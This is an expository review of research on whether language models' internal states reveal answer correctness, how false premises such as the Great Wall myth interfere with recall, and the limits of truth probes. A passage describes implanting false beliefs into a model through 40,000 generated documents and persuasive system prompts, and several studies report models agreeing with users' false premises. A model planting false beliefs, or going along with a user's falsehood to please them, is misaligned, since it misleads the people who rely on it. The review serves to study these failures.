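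A single feature can do nearly as well. In a small Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that separated questions the model would answer correctly from those it would get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, the feature is active on statements about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

### Predicting correctness from the answer itself

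A probe predicts whether an answer is correct more accurately once the model has written it, provided the probe reads the right token. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let models write freely and then located the words that determine whether a reply is correct, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The signal was strong right after the question, faded as the reply went on and peaked at these words. The table gives AUROC for two chat models. Its last column uses the lowest output score among the answer's tokens instead of a probe.

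| Questions | Model | Probe at end of question | Probe at answer words | Output scores at answer words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, trivia questions | Mistral 7B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Winobias, working out whom a pronoun refers to | Mistral 7B | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Winobias | Llama 3 8B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Maths | Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
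| Maths | Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Letting the probe read the answer words as well as the question raised its score by 0.06 to 0.09 on trivia and by at least 0.20 on maths. This fits the account that a model can retrieve a fact while processing the question but works out a calculation as it writes.

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM Microscope* that a simple classifier, applied at the first token of a model's reply, predicts whether the answer is correct with about 75% accuracy. They tested six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on TriviaQA and the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The classifiers that read hidden states directly averaged 74% on both question sets. Always guessing each model's more common outcome, correct or incorrect, would average 63% on TriviaQA and 62% on MMLU, so these classifiers gain 11 percentage points on TriviaQA and 12 on MMLU.

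Asking the model how confident it was sometimes worked better than using a hidden-state classifier. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, confidence stated after the answer had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.647 for the classifier. For the two Llama 2 models, stated confidence was close to useless.

Another of their measures tracked how much the feed-forward networks, which also enrich the subject during recall, changed the model's word probabilities. It predicted correctness on TriviaQA's open-ended questions, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77, but was close to chance on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, at 0.54 to 0.56.

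### Why these predictors may fail elsewhere

Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but none could fall below it, because the researchers counted 0.4 as 0.6, for example, to allow for signals that reverse between datasets. The probes rarely did better than the model's output scores alone. They transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions.

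A more basic problem is that a probe may only be recognising easy questions. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) finds that most studies predicting the outcome of a model's reasoning from its internals do not control for difficulty. Controls can change the picture:

- In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models drew conclusions from sets of premises. Before the answer, a baseline of four simple features, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every hidden-state probe when tested under transfer.
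- In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, hidden states improved predictions of correctness by about 3 percentage points at most over features of the prompt, which was within the noise.
- *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested models that run the same layers repeatedly. A probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758 before any answer appeared, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. On a second set of questions, however, features of the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states did.

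By these measures, a question about the Great Wall might look easy whether or not its premise was true.

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used their probe to choose one. Comparing answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. On trivia questions that Mistral 7B usually got wrong but sometimes got right, using the probe raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points for some types of error. When the correct answer was among the 30, the hidden states often distinguished it from the wrong ones, even though the model wrote a wrong one more often.

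## How a false premise interferes with recall

A question about an altered fact contains a wrong answer, whereas an ordinary recall question contains no answer. For example, both the false date in the question about Yang Liwei's flight and the true date could affect the reply. Researchers have studied this interference by tracing the false words through a model and by changing a question's wording while keeping the underlying fact the same.

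### Altered facts in Llama 2

Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, looked at what the wrong detail does inside two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Both models are now old and small. The researchers took facts from Wikidata, a public database, about the release years of films and the prizes people have won. They turned these facts into false-premise questions in three steps:

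1. They asked the model directly about each fact, and kept the fact only if the correct year or prize appeared in the reply.
2. They replaced the correct year or prize with a wrong one.
3. They inserted the altered fact into four question templates.

One example is the question of why Albert Einstein received the 1920 Nobel Prize in Physics. He received the 1921 prize. A bad reply gives the right reason, his explanation of the photoelectric effect, but repeats the wrong year.

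Of 950 prize facts, 237 passed the first step for the smaller model and 457 for the larger one. The film set began with 5,509 facts and ended with 1,001 for each model, which suggests the researchers stopped at a fixed number.

Yuan and colleagues report that the larger model correctly answered 100% of the direct questions about films, but only 24.3% of the false-premise questions. The first score had to be 100% because they had discarded every fact the model got wrong. This shows only that the model could produce each fact once, not that it could do so reliably. Asking the direct questions again in different words would have made the comparison fairer.

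### Which words affect the recalled fact

To test how the false detail affects recall, Yuan and colleagues had the model read a false-premise question and then fill in a blank with the true fact. The text containing the blank began "According to my knowledge" and named the subject and the relation. They expected a question that misled the model to also interfere with this completion.

They then estimated how much the completion depended on each earlier word. For each layer, the score was:

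S = | Σ A × ∂L/∂A |

Here A is the attention weight that a head gives to a word, L is the model's error on the completion, and ∂L/∂A is how fast the error changes as the weight changes. The sum runs over the heads in the layer. A high score means that attention to the word strongly affects the completion.

On the prize questions, the early layers depended mostly on the false detail, and more so when the model went on to give a bad reply. The middle layers depended mostly on the subject, and the final layers on the false detail again. Yuan and colleagues describe the middle stage as the model checking the fact against the subject, but the scores do not establish this, because ordinary recall also draws on the subject in the middle and upper layers. The formula also takes an absolute value, so a high score could mean that attention to a word either helped or harmed the correct answer.

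### Measuring the effect of one attention head

A second experiment does separate help from harm. It measures the influence of a single attention head with three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the original false-premise question, and the researchers store the output of every head.
2. In the masked run, it reads the same question with a meaningless placeholder, such as "XX", instead of the false detail. The researchers store the outputs again.
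3. In the replace-and-freeze run, it reads the original question once more. The researchers replace the chosen head's output with the one from the masked run and hold all the other heads at their clean-run outputs.

The head's influence is the change in the score of the correct answer:

influence = score in the replace-and-freeze run − score in the clean run

Suppose the correct year has a score of 5.0 in the clean run and 5.3 after the replacement. The influence is 0.3, so this head was lowering the score of the correct year when it processed the false one. (These figures are invented.)

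Without freezing, a change in one head would alter the inputs to all the later heads, and the result would mix their effects with those of the changed head. But the method misses any effect that one head has through another. Yuan and colleagues also tested heads only one at a time, because testing combinations would have taken too much computation.

In the smaller model, the most influential heads were mainly in the first half of its 32 layers, and a few had much more influence than the rest. Yuan and colleagues named these false premise heads. They examined two on example questions, found that both attended mostly to nearby words, and concluded that the heads process the false year without connecting it to the film. Two heads are weak evidence for that conclusion, especially without a comparison to heads that had little influence, which might also attend mostly to nearby words.

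### Switching off the selected heads

If these heads cause the errors, disabling them should improve the replies. Yuan and colleagues set the output of the selected heads to zero at the false words only. They disabled five of the smaller model's roughly 1,000 heads, and 15 or 20 of the larger model's 1,600. As a control, they also disabled randomly chosen heads, but they report those results only for films. The last column gives the best result among three existing methods that adjust a model's internal states or word probabilities to make its answers more truthful.

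| Model and questions | No change | Random heads off | Selected heads off | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, films | 46.5% | 46.2% | 77.7% | 51.5% |
| 7B, prizes | 14.4% | Not reported | 38.6% | 23.2% |
| 13B, films | 24.3% | 23.9% | 59.0% | 37.5% |
| 13B, prizes | 4.8% | Not reported | 24.3% | 23.6% |

Disabling random heads made almost no difference, so disruption alone does not explain the improvement on films. The choice of heads also carried over between topics. When Yuan and colleagues selected heads using prize questions and disabled them on film questions, the smaller model scored about 77%, nearly as high as with heads selected on films. The larger model scored between 38% and 63%, depending on which prize template they used to select the heads.

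This is good evidence that a few heads in the smaller model make it less likely to include the correct year in its reply. The evidence is weaker for the larger model. On prizes, an existing method that did not target these heads came within one percentage point, and even with the selected heads turned off, the model failed on three quarters of the questions.

### What the accuracy figures count

A reply counted as correct if the true year or prize appeared anywhere in it. This rule works well for some questions and badly for others, as the results for each film template show:

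| Question | 7B, before | 7B, after | 13B, before | 13B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why was the film [title] released in [false year]? | 78.9% | 94.3% | 52.1% | 82.0% |
| What was the film [title] released in [false year] describing about? | 41.5% | 81.0% | 42.1% | 80.5% |
| What was the [false year] film [title] about? | 41.7% | 65.1% | 2.3% | 49.7% |
| Who are the main characters in the [false year] film [title]? | 24.1% | 70.5% | 0.8% | 23.8% |

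Someone asked to list a film's main characters has little reason to mention its release year. If the model lists them correctly but ignores the wrong year in the question, its reply counts as a failure. Such a reply leaves the user's mistake uncorrected, but it contains no false statement and does not show that the false year interfered with recall. The larger model's score of 0.8% on this template may therefore reflect what its replies usually include more than what it could recall. The researchers report no control that asks the same question without a year, which would have shown how often the true year appears anyway.

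The rule can also be too generous, because it counts any reply that mentions the true year as a success, even if the reply doesn't point out the question's error. The rise from 46.5% to 77.7% therefore shows how much more often the true year appeared, and corrections of the false premise may have risen by less.

Disabling the heads at the false year also keeps some of the information about that year from reaching the rest of the model. The question becomes more like one that never mentioned a year, and the correct year becomes easier to recall. This supports the claim that the false words interfere with recall, but it does not show that the model got better at detecting false premises. The method is limited as a practical remedy because someone has to know which words are false before disabling the heads there. Yuan and colleagues do not report how it affects answers to questions with true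 premises.

### An uncertainty score that needs the answer key

Yuan and colleagues also claim that models are more uncertain when they give a bad reply to a false-premise question. Their best measure predicted bad replies to film questions with an AUROC of 0.86 for the smaller model and 0.91 for the larger one. But across several sampled replies, the measure counts all the correct ones as a single meaning and each incorrect one as a separate meaning. If ten samples all gave the same false explanation, it would count ten meanings, whereas semantic entropy would count one and be zero.

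Sorting the samples this way requires knowing which are correct, so Yuan and colleagues' score cannot predict errors in this form without an external source of knowledge, although they suggest it could. Two measures that do not require knowing the correct answers did far worse. The probability of the model's answer had AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.63 for the two models, and an average over several samples had AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.64.

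### Tests of attention heads in other models

A limited literature search found no study that repeated the experiment on newer text-only models, so it is unknown whether they contain similar heads. The closest later work, *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026), tests models that accept images as well as text. It compares two runs with the same image, one with a false premise in the text and one without. Copying a head's output from the run without the false premise into the other shows whether that head makes the model favour the answer the false text implies.

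Some heads had this effect, and others counteracted it. Yuan and colleagues would have missed the second group, because they selected only heads whose replacement raised the score of the correct answer. A bad reply may therefore depend on the balance between the two groups. The comparison with Llama 2 is loose, though, because the image supplies the correct answer, so the model does not have to recall it from training.

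### Changing the wording while keeping the fact

The film templates all use the same facts, but the smaller model's accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 78.9% before any intervention. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied the effect of wording with Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text. They took 25 well-known facts and presented a false version of each in Italian in five ways. The model got 29 of the 125 prompts wrong. It correctly answered all 20 control questions, which had true premises.

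| How the prompt presents the falsehood | Wrong replies out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Takes it for granted in a question | 18 |
| Says that everyone agrees on it | 4 |
| Attributes it to an invented source | 3 |
| States it openly as a premise | 3 |
| Suggests it in a leading question | 1 |

The first row accounts for 18 of the 29 errors. Each of the other four wordings led to fewer errors, by more than chance would explain, even with only 25 facts. Davide and Collovà call the fourth wording "false premise", but it states the falsehood openly, so only the first row contains false premises in the sense used here.

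The wordings differ in more than presupposition. A typical question in the first row is how many inhabitants London, capital of France, has. Prompts in the other rows end with a request for the correct name, which invites the model to correct the falsehood. According to the caption of the published table, the question is identical in every row, but according to the text of the paper, the question in the presupposed version is about something else.

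In the published list of prompts, some of the presupposed questions ask for the fact that the falsehood replaces, such as "Who composed Verdi's Barber of Seville?" and "In which city is the Leaning Tower of Venice?" The model got both wrong, although it had answered correctly when the same falsehoods appeared in the other four wordings. Presupposition can therefore cause errors even when the question asks for that fact. There are too few of these questions to tell how much more often the model errs when the question asks about something else.

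Two of the presupposed questions have the same form as "Why is the Great Wall visible from the Moon?" One assumes that diamond is made of iron and asks why it is so hard. The model's reply included the correct element, carbon. The other asks why silver has the chemical symbol Au, and the reply did not mention gold, the metal with that symbol.

### Evidence that recall continues after a wrong reply

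Davide and Collovà used a Jacobian lens to look for the missing answers inside Minerva. The lens estimates how a hidden state partway through the model would affect the final output, and converts that estimate into a score for each word. In 25 of the 29 errors, the correct word was among the ten highest-scoring words in at least one layer between 61% and 94% of the way through the model, so the false words had evidently not stopped the model from retrieving it.

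This does not show that the model had registered the premise as false. A question that mentions the capital of France could easily bring up "Paris" by association, without the model comparing Paris with London. The lens also gave high scores to the names of rival painters when the question was about the Mona Lisa, so a word can score highly without being the model's answer.

Davide and Collovà tested whether the false word was suppressing the true one by removing the false word's direction from the hidden states in those layers. This corrected 11 of the 25 replies, partly corrected five, left six unchanged and made three worse. Removing a random direction, an unrelated word's direction or the true word's direction corrected none. Two people judged the main results without knowing which intervention had produced each reply.

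The corrections may also have a less interesting explanation, because removing a word's direction makes that word hard for the model to write. When the researchers removed the true word's direction on 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, the word disappeared from 99 of the replies. One reply credited the Mona Lisa to "an Italian artist named Italian painter". So the model may write "Rossini" only because it can no longer write "Verdi" and "Rossini" was its next candidate. Even so, the correct name ranked just below the false one, which fits the lens results.

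Davide and Collovà also trained a probe to distinguish true premises from false ones. It was 77% accurate at layer 10 of 32, but removing the probe's direction from the hidden states corrected none of the 25 replies. They conclude that a model can contain information that does not control what it writes. However, they removed the direction only from the later layers, where the probe was about 61% accurate, which weakens the test and leaves open whether the same information affects the reply at layer 10.

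### When a model knows the fact consistently

A single correct reply could be luck, so asking about the same fact several times and in opposite directions is a better test of knowledge. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, did this with positions that German political parties had declared for a voting advice website. For each position, they asked whether it was true that the party supported a policy and whether it was true that the party did not. They sampled three replies to each question, for a total of six per position.

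They then put the false version into a different kind of question. One asked whether voters had discovered that the centre-right CDU/CSU wanted Germany to give up the euro for its own currency. The word "discover" presupposes that the party holds this view, which it does not. GPT-4o rejected the falsehood in 38.1% of its replies, Llama 3 8B in 20.7% and Mistral 7B in 10.4%, counting replies in which the model said it did not know. Many of the other replies, especially Llama's, were unclear, but GPT-4o clearly accepted the falsehood in 41.4% of cases and Mistral in 64.1%.

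GPT-4o handled falsehoods much better when it knew the relevant facts. When it had answered at most one of the six direct questions correctly, it accepted the falsehood in all three samples for 85.4% of the questions. When it had answered all six correctly, it rejected the falsehood in all three samples for only 52.7%. Mistral did worse, and its most common result was to accept the falsehood in every sample even when it had answered all six direct questions correctly.

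On direct questions, GPT-4o was right 89.5% of the time when the correct answer was "yes", but only 63.6% when it was "no". For Mistral, the figures were 80.1% and 43.1%. Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this to people agreeing with each other to avoid embarrassment, although a tendency to say "yes" would produce the same numbers. The correct answer to "Is the Great Wall visible from the Moon?" is "no", so a model with this tendency could get the direct question wrong even though it has the fact. Also asking whether the Wall is invisible from the Moon would help show whether a wrong answer comes from this tendency or from not having the fact.

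### Triggers and the strength of a presupposition

Linguists call a word or phrase that introduces a presupposition a trigger. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) gives the example "As you know, we've completed the wall", where "know" takes for granted that the wall is complete. A definite phrase can also be a trigger, as in "Who took the photograph of the Great Wall from the Moon?", which takes for granted that the photograph exists. The study, a companion to the one on party positions, used false claims about well-known politicians and varied the trigger, the sentence around it and how probable the scenario was.

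*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* compares five levels of presupposition strength, using about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. Applied to the Great Wall, they might look like this:

1. Neutral: "Is the Great Wall visible from the Moon?"
2. Mild: "I think the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Is that right?"
3. Unequivocal: "What evidence shows that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon?"
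4. Writing request: "Write a report on how the Great Wall is visible from the Moon."
5. Writing demand: "Write an article proving that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and cite your sources."

The "why" question is closest to the third level. The researchers tested the models in December 2025, and a separate language model judged whether each reply agreed with the claim. The table gives each model's accuracy averaged over all five levels. For GPT-5 Mini, "without reasoning" means its minimal reasoning setting.

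| Model | False claims, without reasoning | False claims, with reasoning | True claims, without reasoning | True claims, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% | 58.1% | 64.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% | 67.2% | 76.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7% | 66.3% | 80.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% | 68.3% | 74.3% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 82.8% |
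| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 73.7% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

Reasoning helped every model with false claims. GPT-OSS 20B also improved on true claims, so it got better at telling true claims from false ones. Qwen 3 8B gained 12.5 percentage points on false claims but lost 7 on true ones, which suggests that part of its gain came from disagreeing more often in general.

As the presupposition got stronger, the models agreed more often with both true and false claims. At the strongest level, even with reasoning, they failed to challenge between 37% and 70% of the false claims. Some of these failures may come from following the writing instruction, since a model told to write an article proving a claim can only challenge it by declining part of the task. The "why" question contains no such instruction, so its failure rate is probably lower.

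## Why a popular myth can resemble a known fact inside a model

An altered date usually appears only in the question put to the model. The Great Wall myth also appears many times in training text, so a model that accepts it may be recalling it much as it recalls that the Wall is in China.

Early evidence suggests that models repeat people's misconceptions. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief, such as what happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds. Lin and colleagues tested several models, including GPT-3, and the best was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, which Lin and colleagues say is expected if models learn false answers from their training text. These models are now obsolete, so their scores are mainly of historical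 interest. The watermelon question also contains no false premise, so a model that gets it wrong has introduced the misconception itself.

### Errors produced by recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied what happens inside a model when it makes such errors. They sorted completions of factual sentences into three categories:

- **Factual associations** are correct answers.
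- **Associated hallucinations** are false answers that a model produces through a strong learned link with the subject. A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", because Obama's name often appears near that city's. He was born in Honolulu.
- **Unassociated hallucinations** are false answers that depend little on the subject. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston might say that she was born in Portland, which is simply a plausible city.

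They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 unfinished sentences, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. To sort the errors, they used the fact that attention carries information about the subject to the final token during recall:

1. They recorded the model's next-token probabilities, P.
2. They blocked the flow of attention from the subject and recorded the new probabilities, Q.
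3. They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where M is the average of P and Q:

JS = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

4. They set a threshold at the average divergence for correct answers. Errors above it counted as associated, and the rest as unassociated.

The divergence is zero if nothing changes and about 0.69 at most. Suppose only two cities are possible, and blocking attention cuts the probability of "Chicago" from 0.9 to 0.3. The divergence is about 0.21. If the probability of "Portland" falls only from 0.40 to 0.35, it is about 0.001. (These probabilities are invented.)

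| Category | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations made up 16% of Llama's errors, but this share depends on a strict threshold. An error counted as associated only if it relied on the subject more than the average correct answer did. A lower threshold would have put more errors in this group.

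In Llama, associated hallucinations resembled correct answers at several stages of recall. The subject's hidden states had about the same magnitude for both, but were about 5% smaller in some middle layers for unassociated hallucinations. By layer 25 of 32, the final token's hidden states varied widely between sentences for correct answers and associated hallucinations, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated.) The average was about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations, presumably because the model had added little information about each person and the states still reflected the shared sentence template.

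### Detecting these errors and training models to refuse

Cheang and colleagues then tested whether existing methods could tell the errors from correct answers. They trained separate probes for the two kinds of error, each on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers. The table gives AUROC for Llama.

| What the detector uses | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Final token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
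| Subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the final token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The answer's probability separated associated hallucinations from correct answers no better than guessing. Sampling five answers and checking their consistency did better, with an AUROC of 0.62, but that was well below the 0.84 it reached on unassociated hallucinations.

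The same difference appeared when models were fine-tuned to refuse questions they would get wrong. After training on unassociated hallucinations, Llama refused 82% of new examples of that kind. After training on associated ones, it refused only 33% of new examples. The model trained on unassociated hallucinations refused associated ones (28%) about as often as questions it had originally answered correctly (29.5%), so it had evidently not learned to treat associated hallucinations differently from facts.

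### How far the labels determine the result

Part of this result is circular. Cheang and colleagues labelled an error as associated when blocking attention to the subject had a large effect, so those errors were expected to show strong attention to the subject. They acknowledge this, but reply that two tests they didn't use for labelling, corrupting the hidden states of the subject and corrupting those of the final token, also had similar effects on correct answers and associated hallucinations.

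That reply is only partly convincing. If blocking attention to the subject changes the output, corrupting the hidden state that attention reads should usually change the output too. The labels may also be biased towards confident errors, since a probability of 0.9 can drop further than one of 0.2. That bias would help explain why answer probability could not separate associated hallucinations from correct answers.

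The probe results are harder to explain this way. The labelling did not prevent hidden states from containing a separate sign of truth, and the probes had 2,000 labelled examples to learn it from. The best probe reached 0.69, which is weak but clearly better than chance. This supports the claim in the paper's full title that internal states "mainly" reflect recall, though they may also contain some information about correctness.

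These experiments used sentences about people, each of which had a true completion, rather than false-premise questions. The models studied for recall and detection also hadn't been trained as chat assistants, so the experiments provide little evidence about what determines whether an assistant corrects a user.

### What this suggests about the Great Wall

Applying this research to the Great Wall myth is an inference. Many texts mention the Great Wall alongside "visible from the Moon" or "visible from space", so the model has probably learned to associate them strongly. If it explains why the Wall is visible, it may be producing an associated hallucination, with high confidence and hidden states similar to those of ordinary recall.

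A model may also correct a false premise from recall. Texts that debunk the myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon mention the Wall and the Moon together, as do texts that repeat it. A model that replies "That's a common myth" may be recalling a famous correction without comparing the Wall's width with what an eye can resolve. Repeating the myth and correcting it would then both depend heavily on the subject, so we could not tell from signs of recall which reply the model is about to give.

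The same link between "Great Wall" and "visible" can also help a model complete a true sentence, because "visible" is a good next word after "It is a myth that the Great Wall is".

A popular myth can influence the reply through the model's memory as well as the question, so disabling attention heads at the false words might help less than it did with the altered film dates in Llama 2.

A researcher could test this account by blocking attention to "Great Wall" as the model begins its reply, both when it accepts the myth and when it corrects it. Large changes in both replies would suggest that both depend on recall.

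### Whether hidden states show that a statement is true

Cheang and colleagues' conclusion challenges *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, in which Azaria and Mitchell argued in 2023 that a model's hidden states show whether a statement is true. They collected true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts, then trained a small neural network to tell them apart using the model's hidden states. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth to check that it had not merely learned about one subject.

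Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues reproduced the experiment in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025). The classifier was about 83% accurate on average at the middle layer of Llama 2 7B, as in the original. Asking the model whether each statement was true was about 56% accurate. But the true and false statements were often easy to tell apart, because random substitutions had produced falsehoods such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Such a sentence is improbable as well as false, so the classifier might have been detecting the improbability.

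*Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a critique by two philosophers, tested similar classifiers that had been trained on statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" on negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of six did worse than chance on LLaMA 30B, as one would expect if they gave too little weight to the word "not". Adding some negated sentences to the training set did not solve the problem.

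The critique also tested a method that needs no labels. Contrast-consistent search, devised by Burns and colleagues, gives a probe pairs of opposite statements and trains it to minimise:

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

p₁ is the score for a statement and p₂ is the score for its negation. The first term is small when the two scores add up to about 1, and the second term is small when either score is near zero. A probe for truth would meet both conditions, but a probe that only detects "not" could in principle meet them too. On LLaMA 30B, the probes met both conditions but were only 50% to 57% accurate.

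Another objection in the same critique is that a probe can learn any property that coincides with truth in its training examples, such as whether people commonly believe a statement or whether textbooks assert it. Chinese school textbooks did assert that the Great Wall was visible from space, so a probe that accurately detects what textbooks assert could classify this myth as true.

The table shows the score each kind of probe would probably give to three statements about the Wall. These scores are predictions. The third statement is a falsehood invented for the comparison.

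| What the probe detects | "The Great Wall is in China" | "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon" | "The Great Wall is roofed with copper" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | High | Low | Low |
| A strong learned link | High | High | Low |
| Common belief | High | High or uncertain | Low |

Only the myth can be used to tell the explanations apart. Test sets made by random substitution contain many falsehoods like the copper roof claim, so a probe can score well on them whichever property it detects.

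In the first of two harder tests, Servedio and colleagues chose false statements to which the model assigned a high likelihood and kept only facts it appeared to have learned. For Llama 2, the classifier's average accuracy fell to about 74% when it was trained on the original statements, and was 77% when it was trained on the new ones. These results support Azaria and Mitchell, because the classifiers still worked on likely-looking falsehoods.

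In the second test, Servedio and colleagues sampled ten of the model's own answers to each trivia question and kept the questions it got right about half the time. The best average accuracy for a classifier separating right answers from wrong ones was 59%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Because each question had both right and wrong answers, recognising easy questions would help the classifier little, so 59% may be a better estimate of how much it learned about truth.

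It may also underestimate what the hidden states contain, because Servedio and colleagues read them at the last token, while Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the words that give the answer. Together, the results suggest that hidden states contain information about correctness, but that a classifier can easily pick up something else instead. This difference matters especially for widely repeated falsehoods.

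### Famous and obscure falsehoods

*Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compares familiar and unfamiliar statements that are not facts. Familiar ones came from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Unfamiliar ones used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

Researchers trained a probe on hidden states from 16 models to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled one group of untrue statements as true, trained the probe again and counted how many of its judgments changed. As a control, they did the same with random numbers in place of hidden states.

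| Topic | Familiar fiction relabelled | Unfamiliar inventions relabelled | Random numbers relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 1.1% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Medical treatments | 1.3% | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| Word definitions | 8.2% | 40.6% | 7.3% |

(The published counts for fictional word definitions give 9.0%, not 8.2%, but the pattern is the same.)

The models did not change during this test, so the percentages reflect how their hidden states are arranged. Statements with invented names lay close to both true and false ones, so relabelling them moved the probe's boundary. Familiar fiction lay much further away and could be relabelled without changing the probe's other classifications. Dies and colleagues conclude that a statement's familiarity matters more than its wording.

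A model might also represent a famous myth separately from true statements, as it can with fiction, if it has often read that the claim is a myth. That would make the myth easier to recognise. But fiction usually appears in stories, while many books have stated as fact that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, so the model's hidden states for that myth could instead be close to those for true statements.

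Cheang and colleagues' data suggest that a model's errors about famous subjects are more likely to resemble recall. The researchers divided people into three groups by how often readers viewed their Wikipedia pages. For the least popular group, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated ones. For the most popular group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Llama therefore made fewer errors about famous people, but the share of errors that were associated hallucinations, the kind that resembles recall, rose from about 1% to 29%. Most errors about famous people were still unassociated hallucinations, which are easily detected.

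Neither study compares famous false premises with obscure ones, and a limited literature search found no study that does. A fair comparison would keep the subject the same, such as by asking a model why the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and why it is roofed with copper. Any difference would then have to come from the claims.

### Claims supplied in the prompt and claims learned in training

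In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared false claims that a model had only read in its prompt with false claims it had learned through further training. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. For the prompted version, they had a language model write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) for each claim and used the most effective one. For the trained version, they generated 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

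An ordinary truth probe on Llama 3.3 70B did not reveal the difference. The researchers trained it on general knowledge and applied it to the new facts. With either method, it usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. The main exceptions were blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

Slocum and colleagues used a stricter probe to test whether Llama 3.1 8B represents false facts differently from true ones. They gave the model 20 of each and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. It detected most of the false facts, including those supplied by prompt. The ones it missed came from document training and were the most plausible: all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of five about earlier events. A standard probe can therefore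 classify a claim in a prompt as true even though the model represents it differently from genuine knowledge.

The difference does not prove that the model disbelieves the claim. Slocum and colleagues found that a probe of this kind relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios and to how ordinary a text seems. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web text, which may have helped the probe identify them.

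The models' replies provide separate evidence. Models that had only read the claim in a prompt often abandoned it when told to answer from common sense and first principles. Models trained on the documents mostly kept it, and many defended it in a debate against another model. Extra reasoning made little difference in a version of Qwen3 32B trained the same way. Claims that contradicted basic world knowledge held up less well.

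A false-premise question resembles the prompts in this experiment but is much weaker, because it gives no argument for its assumption. The Wall myth is closer to a claim from the generated training documents, because it appears in many places in the model's training text. The comparison is imperfect because real training text also contains many denials, while the generated documents consistently supported the false claim. If the comparison holds, a probe that detects an obscure false premise could miss the myth.

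### Errors that rewording can correct

A model may have the correct fact and still repeat a myth. People make a similar mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion. The question has a false premise, but the familiar story makes the answer come easily.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, apply the term to language models. If a model's first answer is wrong, they ask the question again in equivalent words, with different instructions and with different settings for choosing tokens. They then label the error:

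- It is a semantic illusion if any of these attempts produces the correct answer.
- It is an expression of uncertainty if none is correct but the model says in at least one that it is unsure.
- It is a confabulation if the model gives a wrong answer with no sign of doubt every time.

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for arbitrary errors that change between samples, so the word has nearly the opposite meaning in their work.

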